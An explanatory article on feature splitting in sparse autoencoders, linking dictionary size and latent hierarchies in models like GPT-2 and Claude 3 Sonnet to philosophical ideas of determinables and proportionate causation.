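# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders: are fine features determinates of coarse ones, and which dictionary size explains a behaviour?

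## What are a sparse dictionary, a determinable and a proportionate cause?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. As a language model such as GPT-2 processes a text, it turns each word into long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret by looking at them. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Many of these items have a recognisable subject, such as a single chemical element or the phrase "make sure". Whoever trains the SAE decides beforehand how many items the dictionary holds.

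In a larger dictionary, several narrower items tend to replace a broad one, an effect researchers call feature splitting. The broad item seems to be related to the narrower ones much as red is to its shades. Philosophers call red a determinable and its shades determinates, and they have studied this relation for about a century. They have also argued over whether red or scarlet is the better cause to cite when a scarlet object makes something happen. Both discussions bear on a practical problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. To explain a model's behaviour, a researcher must decide how finely to divide the model's activity, and the size of the dictionary largely determines this.

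### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers first hoped to understand networks by interpreting individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up an activation list. This failed because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and when it responds, researchers cannot tell which concept caused the response.

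One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network represents, for example that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, set out the simple model behind the idea. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

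$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

A layer of *m* neurons has at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more than *m* features, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one of these also includes part of the others.

In the smallest case, a single neuron carries two features: French pushes its value up and dogs push it down. A French text without a dog might give +0.8, and an English text about a dog −0.8, so the sign is enough to recover both features. In a French text about a dog, the two contributions cancel and neither feature can be recovered. But if each feature appears in one text out of a hundred, independently of the other, this happens only about once in ten thousand texts. Features that are absent from most inputs are called sparse, and they can share space because they rarely clash. Shi and colleagues point out that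 neurons can be polysemantic even when feature directions don't overlap. If the directions are at right angles to each other but tilted relative to the neurons, each neuron still carries a little of several features.

Either way the directions matter more than the neurons, and an SAE is a way of estimating directions when nobody has a list of the features. It consists of an encoder and a decoder, which Leask and colleagues write as follows:

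$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}$$

Here *x* is an activation vector with *n* entries, taken from one place in the network, and *f(x)* is a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*. Each of the *m* positions is a latent. For each latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of *x*, adds a constant and applies σ, a function that sets negative results (and in some designs weak positive ones) to zero. If a number above zero comes out, the latent is active on that input. The decoder stores one direction per latent, the corresponding column of its matrix. Writing *d*ᵢ for that column, the second equation becomes a sum:

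$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

A latent has two parts, a rule for when it activates and a direction it contributes when it does. These don't have to match perfectly, and some of the problems with coarse latents come from mismatches between them.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants over a very large number of activation vectors so as to lower a loss:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$$

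The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the SAE's copy of them. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activity of the latents and is weighted by λ. Some designs add a third term to revive latents that never become active. The penalty is the main reason the latents are interpretable. A dictionary with more directions than the activation vector has entries can copy the vector in infinitely many ways, most of which would be as hard to interpret as the original. The penalty favours copies that use few directions.

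Ideally *S* would count the active latents, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead (the L1 norm). This penalty makes activations smaller than they should be, which harms the reconstruction. Training can also lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to match. Holding every decoder direction at length one prevents this. Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies this quota across a whole batch, so one input can use more latents than another. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a learned threshold below which it stays off.

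An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, while its dictionary size, or width, is the total number of latents available. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same penalty and 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word). The largest had 98,304 latents, 128 times as many as the smallest, which had 768. From the smallest to the largest, L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9, while the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. A larger dictionary therefore need not use many more latents to describe each input, but those latents come from a far longer list.

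A feature belongs to the network under study, whereas a latent belongs to the SAE and may match one feature, cover part of one, blend several, or match nothing the network represents. Researchers label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, or they have a language model write a label and then test how well the label predicts the latent's activity. The word "red" in "the red latent" is therefore a summary of examples. Even a good label is fairly weak evidence that the network has the feature. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

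Stronger claims need an experiment on the network itself, and the sum above shows where to carry it out. To ablate a latent, a researcher runs the network up to the layer in question, subtracts the latent's contribution from the activations and lets the remaining layers run on the result:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

If the model's output changes, the direction was making a difference on that input. Subtracting from the real activations, instead of handing the network the SAE's imperfect copy, keeps the reconstruction error from muddying the comparison. Steering goes the other way. The researcher adds a chosen amount *c* of the latent's direction, whether or not the latent was active:

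$$x' = x + c\, d_i$$

A steering experiment tests whether adding more of a latent's direction produces a behaviour, and an ablation tests whether the behaviour depended on the amount already present. Because directions overlap, either operation can also disturb features with similar directions.

### Determinables and determinates

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced the terms "determinable" and "determinate" in the first volume of his *Logic* (1921). Colour and shape are determinables, and red and circular are determinates under them. Johnson wanted to distinguish "the relation of red to color and the relation of Plato to man". Plato is a member of a kind, whereas red is a specific way of being coloured. Being "a specific way of" having a property is still the core of the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, which also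 lists the features philosophers use to recognise the relation.

A determinate entails its determinable. Whatever is scarlet must be red, and whatever is red must be coloured, but a red thing need not be scarlet, since it might be burgundy. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo stated this as a minimal condition, that *P* determines *Q* only if, necessarily, everything that has *P* has *Q*, and possibly something has *Q* without *P*. He granted that the condition is too weak by itself. Being red and round entails being red, and not vice versa, but "red and round" is not a shade of red.

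A determinate also cannot be defined as its determinable plus an independent property. An old tradition defines a species by adding a differentia to a genus, as when it defines a human being as a rational animal. But no property independent of colour can be added to "coloured" to get "red". Being red and round is not a determinate of being red, because roundness is an independent addition. Likewise, a latent that responds only to blue squares would not be a determinate of a blue latent if blue and square are independent features that the SAE has merged into one unit.

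Determinates of the same determinable exclude each other when they are at the same level. A surface cannot be red all over and blue all over at the same time, but it can be red and round, because round falls under a different determinable. An object with a determinable must also have some determinate of it at every level, so a red thing is always some particular shade of red, whether or not we can see or name that shade.

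Whether a property is a determinable or a determinate also depends on what it is compared with. Red is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet, so it is specific compared with colour and general compared with scarlet. If a chain of such properties has ends, the most general property is only a determinable, the most specific is only a determinate, and those in between are both.

Determinates of the same determinable also resemble one another in the respect that the determinable names, and they can often be ordered by similarity, as red is closer to orange than to blue. Colours are ordered by hue, saturation and brightness. A determinable is also more than an arbitrary disjunction. Yellow is more specific than "yellow or angry", to use John Searle's example, but we would not call yellow a way of being yellow-or-angry. Some philosophers hold that red is nothing over and above the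 disjunction of scarlet, crimson, burgundy and so on, but even on their view these shades belong together in a way that yellow and angry do not.

Few of these marks hold without exception, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers drew them from a small set of favourite cases. A sauce can be both sweet and sour, so determinates of taste do not always exclude each other. It is unclear whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or to a hexagon. An iridescent feather may look red from one side and blue from the other, and have no single shade of its own. A pair of properties can therefore lack one mark and still be a determinable and its determinate, but a pair that lacks most of them is a poor candidate.

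Finally, determinables and determinates do not compete for causal influence. If a bird reacts to a scarlet patch, both the patch's redness and its scarletness can have caused the reaction. The remaining question is which of them a good explanation should mention.

### Proportionate causes

In Yablo's example, a pigeon called Sophie has been trained to peck at red targets and no others. She is shown a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson one, and an explanation that cites scarlet leaves that out. An explanation that cites only the target's having some colour or other is too general, because she would not have pecked at a blue one. "Red" has the right amount of detail, so the target's being red is proportionate, or proportional, to its effect, as the philosopher of science James Woodward puts it when he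 retells the story in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021).

Yablo's main aim was to show how a mental state, such as a pain, could cause a wince even though some brain state was already sufficient for the wince. He argued that the wince would still have occurred if the pain had taken a somewhat different neural form, so the brain state includes more detail than the effect requires. His later essay *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* turns this idea into a test. One possible cause *x* screens off another, *y*, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had *x* occurred without *y*. A cause is proportional when none of its parts screens it off and it screens off everything that has it as a part. In this sense of "part", red is part of scarlet because scarlet is a more specific form of red.

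By this test, red is the proportionate cause of Sophie's pecking. Had the target been red without being scarlet, she would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. Had it been coloured without being red, she would not have pecked, so colour does not screen off red. Sophie's cousin Alice, a bird from the same literature, pecks only at scarlet. Had the same target been red but not scarlet, Alice would not have pecked, so in her case red does not screen off scarlet, and scarlet is the proportionate cause. Both birds make the same movement at the same target, but their pecking depends on colour in different ways. A cause is therefore proportionate only relative to a particular effect and the way that effect depends on its causes.

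Woodward rebuilt proportionality on his interventionist account of causation, according to which a cause is something one could change and thereby change the effect. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, says that proportionality depends on whether changes in the state of the cause "line up" with changes in the state of the effect, and whether the description of either contains irrelevant detail. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, summarises the interventionist account. An intervention sets a variable to a value independently of its usual causes, without directly affecting anything else in the causal structure. Let *Red* be 1 if the target is red and 0 if it is another colour, and let *Peck* be 1 if Sophie pecks and 0 if she does not. To claim that the redness caused the pecking is to claim that *Peck* would have been 0 had an intervention set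 *Red* to 0. The explanandum, or thing to be explained, is a contrast, namely why Sophie pecked rather than not.

To show where the rival explanations differ, the table treats each as an on-off switch of this kind. It compares what Sophie does with what she would do if the switch were being scarlet, being red or having some colour.

| Target | What Sophie does | Scarlet as the switch | Red as the switch | Any colour as the switch |
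|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks |
| Crimson | Pecks | No peck | Pecks | Pecks |
| Blue | No peck | No peck | No peck | Pecks |
| Colourless | No peck | No peck | No peck | No peck |

All three explanations are right about the scarlet target and differ only in what they imply about other targets. Woodward distinguishes two kinds of failure. The colour explanation implies a dependence that does not exist, since Sophie does not peck at every colour. The scarlet explanation omits the fact that she also pecks at other reds. Blanchard argues that the scarlet explanation also implies something false. On the natural reading, he says, "scarlet" means scarlet rather than any other shade, which implies that switching from scarlet to crimson would have stopped the pecking. For Woodward, omission comes in degrees, so an explanation can be more or less proportionate without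 being simply true or false.

A third option, which Blanchard calls *ScarletMany*, uses a variable with a separate value for each colour and a rule on which Sophie pecks at all the reds and at no other colour. It makes no false predictions and omits nothing, but it includes distinctions, such as that between scarlet and crimson, that don't affect whether Sophie pecks. Philosophers disagree about whether that extra detail is a fault or just a longer way of saying the same thing.

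These ideas apply fairly directly to SAEs. Ablating a latent is an attempt at an intervention, in which the researcher sets one variable to zero regardless of the input and checks whether the behaviour changes. The latents in a dictionary are the variables available, and the dictionary's size limits how coarse or fine they can be. Suppose a neural network, like Sophie, pecks at any red target by outputting "peck". A small SAE trained on its activations might have a single latent that is active on red things, while a larger one might have separate latents for scarlet and crimson and none for red. If the target is scarlet, ablating either the small SAE's red latent or the large SAE's scarlet latent could stop the peck, which raises the question of which latent explains it.

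## What happens to features when the dictionary is made larger?

The red latent that splits into latents for scarlet and crimson was an invented example, but real latents often split in this way as a dictionary grows. A larger dictionary can also contain some latents that have no counterpart in the smaller one, and others that look like blends of several separate latents in the smaller one. Only splitting resembles the relation between a colour and its shades, so anyone who wants to treat fine latents as determinates of coarse ones must first identify which kind of change has occurred.

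### One latent becomes several

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term feature splitting. The team at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

Their clearest example concerns base64, a scheme for writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to be active on every token of such strings. The middle dictionary has three, which together seem to cover the same tokens, and the largest has many more. Two of the three were easy to label, since one is active mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for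 six spaces in a row. They then decoded the strings on which each latent was most active, and only the third latent's strings contained stretches of ordinary text in ASCII, the standard code for English characters.

The letter and digit latents have nearly the same effect on the model's next-token predictions, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues think this comes from how text is divided into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a token with one digit is unlikely to be followed by another digit. A researcher with only the coarse latent would miss this regularity. But the three latents don't divide base64 as neatly as shades divide red, because two of them pick out kinds of character, while the third depends on whether the whole string encodes readable text.

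A second example, from technical writing, is less tidy. The smallest dictionary has three latents for words in technical settings. To trace them into the larger dictionaries, the researchers compared the activations of pairs of latents on tokens where at least one of the pair was active, and linked pairs whose similarity exceeded about 0.4. The larger dictionaries separate topics, and also "the" from "a", which tend to precede slightly different nouns. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Finer related latents raise the probability of more specialised words, such as "dataset" and "classifier" for machine learning, and "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" for gravitation and field theory.

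Bricken and colleagues' diagram of the links between dictionary sizes shows that latents at one size may both split and merge to form the latents at the next. The diagram is therefore not a tree, in which each fine latent would have exactly one coarse parent, as scarlet has red. Merging also makes some splits ambiguous. Often a small dictionary had a latent for a context, such as mathematical text, or for a token, such as "the", where a larger one had latents for a particular token in a particular context. A latent for "the" in mathematical text could have come from either parent.

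Splitting also explained a puzzling result from very small dictionaries. Many of their latents were active on every instance of one token and on nothing else, such as "P" at the start of a word. The network has no obvious reason to use capacity on such a feature, because it could get the same effect by learning which tokens tend to follow each token. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many "P" latents, each active in a different context and with a different effect on the prediction. They concluded that the network had many features for "P" in context, which the small dictionary had failed to distinguish.

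On this evidence, Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary is a kind of summary, covering roughly the same content as a larger one but less precisely. If that were all that happened, making the dictionary larger would only refine the existing features.

### Latents that the smaller dictionary lacks

Anthropic later trained far larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that features split there too, but that the larger SAEs also had latents for concepts the smaller ones did not represent. Leask and colleagues give the example of a larger SAE that had latents for certain individual chemical elements when a smaller one did not. Anthropic mentions lithium in its public summary of the work as one of the elements with its own latent.

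It is hard to tell from labels whether a latent in a larger dictionary refines an earlier one or is new. A smaller dictionary might have a general chemistry latent that is active on lithium, in which case a lithium latent in the larger dictionary refines it. The lithium latent is new if no latent in the smaller dictionary carried anything about lithium, which was then part of the reconstruction error. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* informally pairs latents by label from two Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, one with about one million latents and the other with about 34 million. Some pairs look like a narrowing, as when "descriptions of making weapons or drugs" is matched with descriptions of how to make drugs. Others are only related. For example, a latent for people planning terrorist attacks is paired with one for bomb-making and explosives, which is neither a kind of terrorist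 planning nor a wider category that includes it. Telling refinements from merely related latents requires a test that doesn't depend on labels.

### Stitching one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues designed such a test, which they call SAE stitching. They take latents from a larger SAE, insert them into a smaller SAE trained on the same layer, and measure whether the combined dictionary copies the activations better or worse than the smaller one did alone. The reconstruction becomes a sum over latents from both sources:

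$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in B} g_j(x)\, e_j$$

Here *A* is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE, with activations *f* and decoder directions *d*. *B* is the set taken from the larger SAE, with activations *g* and decoder directions *e*. The constant *b* is an average of the two SAEs' constants, weighted by how many latents each contributes. These were almost identical across dictionaries, so the weighting makes little difference.

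Inserting a latent into the smaller SAE can lower or raise the error. Suppose the real activation vector has a component of length 3 in some direction, and the smaller SAE misses it. This adds 9 to the squared error, and an inserted latent that supplies the component removes that error. If the smaller SAE already supplies the component, a second latent that does the same brings the total to 6, which overshoots by 3 and adds 9 to an error that was close to zero. Leask and colleagues call latents that add missing information novel latents, and those that repeat what is already there reconstruction latents.

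Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so they sort the latents by direction instead. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A latent from the larger SAE counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below a threshold θ:

$$\max_{i}\ \cos(e_j, d_i) < \theta$$

The threshold of 0.7 comes from inserting the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary for GPT-2 Small one at a time into the 768-latent dictionary. Latents with a maximum similarity below 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 45 degrees, tended to lower the error, and those above 0.7 tended to raise it.

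One novel latent, for the phrase "make sure", appears in the dictionary of 1,536. The closest directions in the dictionary of 768 have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. If the smaller SAE lacks this information, it should do especially badly on inputs where the latent is active. Its mean squared error was 3.29 on those inputs and 2.70 on the rest, a gap of 0.59. The larger SAE's error was 2.52 on those inputs and 2.23 on the rest, a gap of 0.29. Both SAEs do somewhat worse when the latent is active, but the gap is about twice as large for the smaller one.

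Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) fell below the threshold, and the same pattern of errors held when Leask and colleagues averaged over them. Some of these latents could be accidents of training, since two SAEs never turn out exactly alike. But in a comparison of SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a close match in the other SAE, so only about 6% would have counted as novel. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents therefore added far more unmatched latents than retraining does.

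Adding all of these unmatched directions to the smaller SAE, without removing anything, lowered its error by almost 10%, compared with a full difference of about 18% between the two dictionaries. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from information that the smaller dictionary had missed, and the rest from better descriptions of information it already captured. This is strong evidence against the view that a small dictionary is only a summary of a larger one, at least for dictionaries this small.

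Reconstruction latents need different treatment, because inserting them without removing anything counts the same information twice. Leask and colleagues link a latent in the smaller SAE to a latent in the larger one whenever their similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents connected by a chain of such links form a group, and all the old latents in a group are replaced with the new ones at once. A group may contain one latent from each SAE, or one old latent and two new ones, which is feature splitting in its original sense. It may also contain several old latents linked to the same new one.

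Leask and colleagues carried out this procedure on five of their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, moving from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288. At each step they first added the novel latents, which raised L0, and then swapped the groups, which almost always lowered it again. The larger dictionary thus describes shared information with fewer active latents. They report that swapping improved reconstruction on average along this path, but also that swaps generally increase reconstruction error. Both could be true if a minority of swaps lowered the error by a large amount, though they do not offer this explanation.

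The complete set of eight dictionaries, which differ only in size, shows how the returns to size diminish.

| Latents in dictionary | L0 | Mean squared error | Fall in error from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
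| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

The first doubling of the dictionary, from 768 to 1,536 latents, reduced the error by 0.50, and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304, reduced it by 0.07. L0 stopped rising at around 6,144 latents.

To check that the result did not depend on GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching on the newer and larger Gemma 2 2B, using published dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They could again move smoothly from the smaller dictionary to the larger. But inserted latents stopped helping above a similarity of 0.4, rather than 0.7, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest neighbour would be novel in GPT-2 and a reconstruction latent in Gemma. Researchers must therefore find the threshold empirically for each pair of SAEs. The 43% share of novel latents also applies only to one pair of GPT-2 dictionaries and one cut-off, so a figure such as "one-third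 novel" would have to refer to a different pair or cut-off.

### Latents that combine several others

Some of the swapped groups did not fit splitting. A single latent in the larger SAE was sometimes close to several latents in the smaller one, as if it combined them. This is feature composition, in which independent features such as blue and square share one latent. The sparsity penalty can favour this because it is lower for one active latent than for two. Stitching separates the three ways a dictionary grows roughly as follows.

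| What growth does | Neighbours in the smaller dictionary | Effect of inserting the new latent alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits a latent | One close neighbour, which other new latents share | Error tends to rise | Base64 divides into letters, digits and encoded text |
| Adds a missing latent | No close neighbour | Error tends to fall | "Make sure" in GPT-2 Small |
| Composes latents | Several close neighbours | Error tends to rise | Blue and square become blue square |

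The rows for splitting and composition can describe the same event. If we look only at the blue latent, we see blue square, blue circle and blue triangle replace it, and we would call that a split. We find blue square's other parent, the square latent, only by looking at all of blue square's neighbours. So a count of the fine latents that a coarse latent "splits into" can include both shades of blue and blue things of various shapes.

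To see how far composition goes, Leask and colleagues tried to take the latents of a large dictionary apart. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The training data were the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with each direction as a single example, and because that is a small data set the meta-SAE went through it 2,000 times. It had 2,304 units of its own, called meta-latents, and it had to rebuild each direction from about four of them:

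$$d_i \approx c + \sum_k a_{ik}\, m_k$$

Here *c* is a constant, the *m*ₖ are the directions of the meta-latents, and only a few of the weights *a*ᵢₖ are nonzero for each *i*. If the latents of the large dictionary were unrelated, a few shared meta-latents would reconstruct their directions poorly. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions.

Many meta-latents have recognisable subjects. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposes into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that begin with R, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These lists mix what we would call a concept's meaning with its associations and spelling.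 The first letter of "rugby" is not part of its meaning, but a language model has to predict spelling as well as meaning, so the letter may be a real part of what GPT-2 represents at that point.

Leask and colleagues ran two checks on these decompositions. In the first, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of the latents and the meta-latents. It then received the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, which shows that the meta-latents carry information about the latent they make up. The test is fairly lenient, though, because the four wrong answers described random latents from the dictionary, and a general hint such as "science" would often be enough to rule them out.

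The second check compared the meta-latents with latents from ordinary SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations. The 2,304 meta-latents had directions similar to those in the dictionary of 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of about the same size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. The latents of a small dictionary can therefore be combined to approximate the directions in a dictionary of 49,152.

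There are two reasons for caution in calling this composition. First, the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein latent from latents for other famous German scientists may be in the remainder. Second, latents can share parts even when no independent features have been merged. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with related subjects have similar directions, which they attribute to similar effects on the model's output. Latents for lithium and sodium would then share a component for "chemical element", and a meta-SAE would find it, but lithium is a kind of element, not a blend of "element" with something independent. The Germany component in the Einstein latent is more plausibly a separate ingredient. A meta-SAE does not distinguish these two kinds of sharing.

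A later paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suggests that the amount of sharing does grow with the dictionary. It applied meta-SAEs to BatchTopK SAEs of several sizes, each time with a quarter as many meta-latents as latents and again about four active. The variance explained rose with dictionary size and reached 55% for the largest. This rise seems to come from how BatchTopK SAEs use additional latents, and not just from the growth of the meta-SAEs, because the same procedure gave a roughly level explained variance for Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the activations without the later ones. For these, it was 42% at the largest size.

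### Families that turn out not to be families

All these comparisons assume that latents with similar directions have related meanings, which is sometimes false. O'Neill and colleagues encountered this problem with text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. They trained SAEs on embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and, separately, 153,000 computer science papers. They focused on three dictionaries per subject, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, and matched each latent in a larger dictionary with the latent in a smaller one whose decoder direction was most similar.

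In astrophysics, one group of matched latents splits as expected. All three dictionaries have a general latent for periodicity in astronomical data, with more specific latents near it, such as one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (very bright galactic nuclei) that appears only in the largest dictionary. Other latents don't split. One for O-type stars, which are hot and massive, recurs in all three dictionaries with similarities above 0.98, and no finer latents appear near it.

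Another group of latents shows how the matching can fail. All three dictionaries have a latent for luminous blue variables, a class of unstable star. In the largest, two more latents are matched to it, one for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, which describe the large-scale universe, and one for Lyman break galaxies. Neither is a kind of star. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the similar acronyms (LBV, LTB and LBG) produced the match. They regard the two extra latents as new, with no corresponding general concept in the smaller dictionaries. A nearest-neighbour search always returns a match, so the match alone is no evidence that one latent came from another.

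A threshold like the one Leask and colleagues use removes some of these accidents, but latents with high similarity can still concern different subjects. O'Neill and colleagues compared their astrophysics SAEs with their computer science SAEs and found pairs of latents with similarities above 0.95 that had little in common except wording, such as one for substructure in dark matter and one for subgraphs.

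Another test was whether families hold together across several dictionary sizes. If latents split cleanly, matching the largest dictionary with the smallest should give the same groups as matching them in two steps through the middle one. For some groups the two routes agreed perfectly, and almost all of these had three members or fewer. For most of the others, the overlap was between 0 and 0.6. The larger families, which would be the most interesting ones for a hierarchy, were thus the least stable.

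This result is not purely an effect of size. O'Neill and colleagues used TopK SAEs, and in their three main dictionaries the number of active latents rose together with the dictionary, from 16 to 32 to 64. When they varied the two separately, each increase made latents less similar across dictionaries. With 16 active latents, more than 1,100 latents from the dictionary of 3,072 had near-identical counterparts in both larger ones, and that number fell sharply as more latents were allowed to be active. So over a third of the small dictionary's latents could survive a tripling of its size unchanged, and how many did so depended on a setting other than size. (The same researchers use "feature family" for something else, a general latent and the narrower latents active alongside it within a single SAE.)

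### Evidence from other models

Leask and colleagues list as limitations that they studied only two language models and no dictionaries on the scale of Anthropic's. More recent work covers other networks but mostly treats dictionary size as a side question. *Med-SegLens (2026)* examined SAEs for models that mark out regions in medical images, with dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation vector. The smallest gave broad latents that were hard to interpret. The largest showed more splitting, but a much higher share of its latents were dead, meaning never active. The middle size gave the best balance. A larger dictionary therefore does not always use its extra latents, so counting latents can overstate how finely an SAE divides the activations.

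Nobody knows how many features networks as large as these have, so it is hard to tell when a split has gone too far. *Superposition as Lossy Compression (2025)* avoided this difficulty by using networks of 64 neurons trained on three simple tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. The tasks limit how many meaningful features the network can have. With dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the layer, the number of features that the SAEs found levelled off as long as the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing at every size tested, even though the number of features in the network could not have grown. Some of the latents in a large dictionary may therefore be fragments created by the SAE, and the same base64 experiment with a different penalty might have ended with a different number of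 latents.

Fragments of this kind would also affect measurements of what a latent does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do? (2026)* evaluates a latent from its decoder direction and the network's weights, partly by measuring how strongly that direction influences where the model attends. Fewer latents passed these tests in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper gives its larger dictionary as one explanation. If a single latent carried a concept, its direction would have the full effect on attention. If several latents share the concept, each contributes a scaled-down version of that direction and its score falls in proportion, even though the group as a whole has the same effect. The paper derives this from the formula for attention and does not test it by training dictionaries of different sizes. If the derivation is right, a latent can look unimportant just because the dictionary is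 large, and a researcher who ablates one fine latent at a time could conclude that the network doesn't use a concept on which its behaviour depends.

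## Why does training split features, and does the splitting ever stop?

An extra latent doesn't change the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty until it is active. Training will therefore use a spare latent for anything that lowers either one, whether or not the network has a matching feature.

### One active latent is cheaper than two

Leask and colleagues illustrate feature composition with an imagined network that represents an object's colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). Six latents, one per colour and one per shape, can describe every object, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as blue square, so that only one is active. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but the larger one has half the L0.

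The L1 penalty falls too. Suppose the blue and square directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1 when present. The dictionary of six then needs two activations totalling 2 to represent a blue square. Its activation vector is the diagonal of a unit square, so a single latent pointing along it needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Adding three textures widens the gap. Separate latents would need three activations totalling 3, while one of 27 combined latents would need an activation of √3, or about 1.73.

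An ordinary encoder can detect these combinations. If blue and square are each 1 when present and 0 otherwise, blue + square − 1 is positive only when both are present. A latent for "blue without square" can use blue − square.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, applied this reasoning to the splits Bricken and colleagues had found. Suppose the network has one feature for the token "the", another for mathematical prose, and others for topology and abstract algebra. A small SAE might learn "the in mathematical prose", because that combination is common. A larger one has room for "the in topology" and "the in abstract algebra". The latents would become more specific as the dictionary grew, even though the network's own features stayed the same.

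Latents for combinations of features can also replace latents for rarer features. Take three features at right angles, each of strength 1, and an SAE with three latents and a penalty of 0.1 per unit of activation. Suppose features 1 and 2 occur together in 20% of inputs and feature 3 occurs in 1%. Replacing the latent for feature 3 with one for the combination of 1 and 2 lowers the penalty for features 1 and 2 by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.012. Missing feature 3 raises the loss by only 0.01 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.009, so the total loss falls. A fourth latent could restore feature 3, but Till points out that features 1 and 2 may occur together in many different proportions, and training could use the fourth latent for another blend of them.

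Early experimental support for this argument was mixed. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* that SAEs trained on small artificial data sets learned combinations of features. A commenter on the post objected that in one data set the "true" features were not the directions that described the data best. One of the researchers agreed that the SAE had not really learned composed features in that case.

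### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both stay

Colour and shape are independent features, but splitting most resembles the division of red into its shades when one feature is a special case of another. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows why the loss also breaks up such hierarchical pairs. He studies dictionary learning without an encoder, so each latent can take whatever non-negative activation best suits each input, and asks which dictionaries cannot be improved by any small change.

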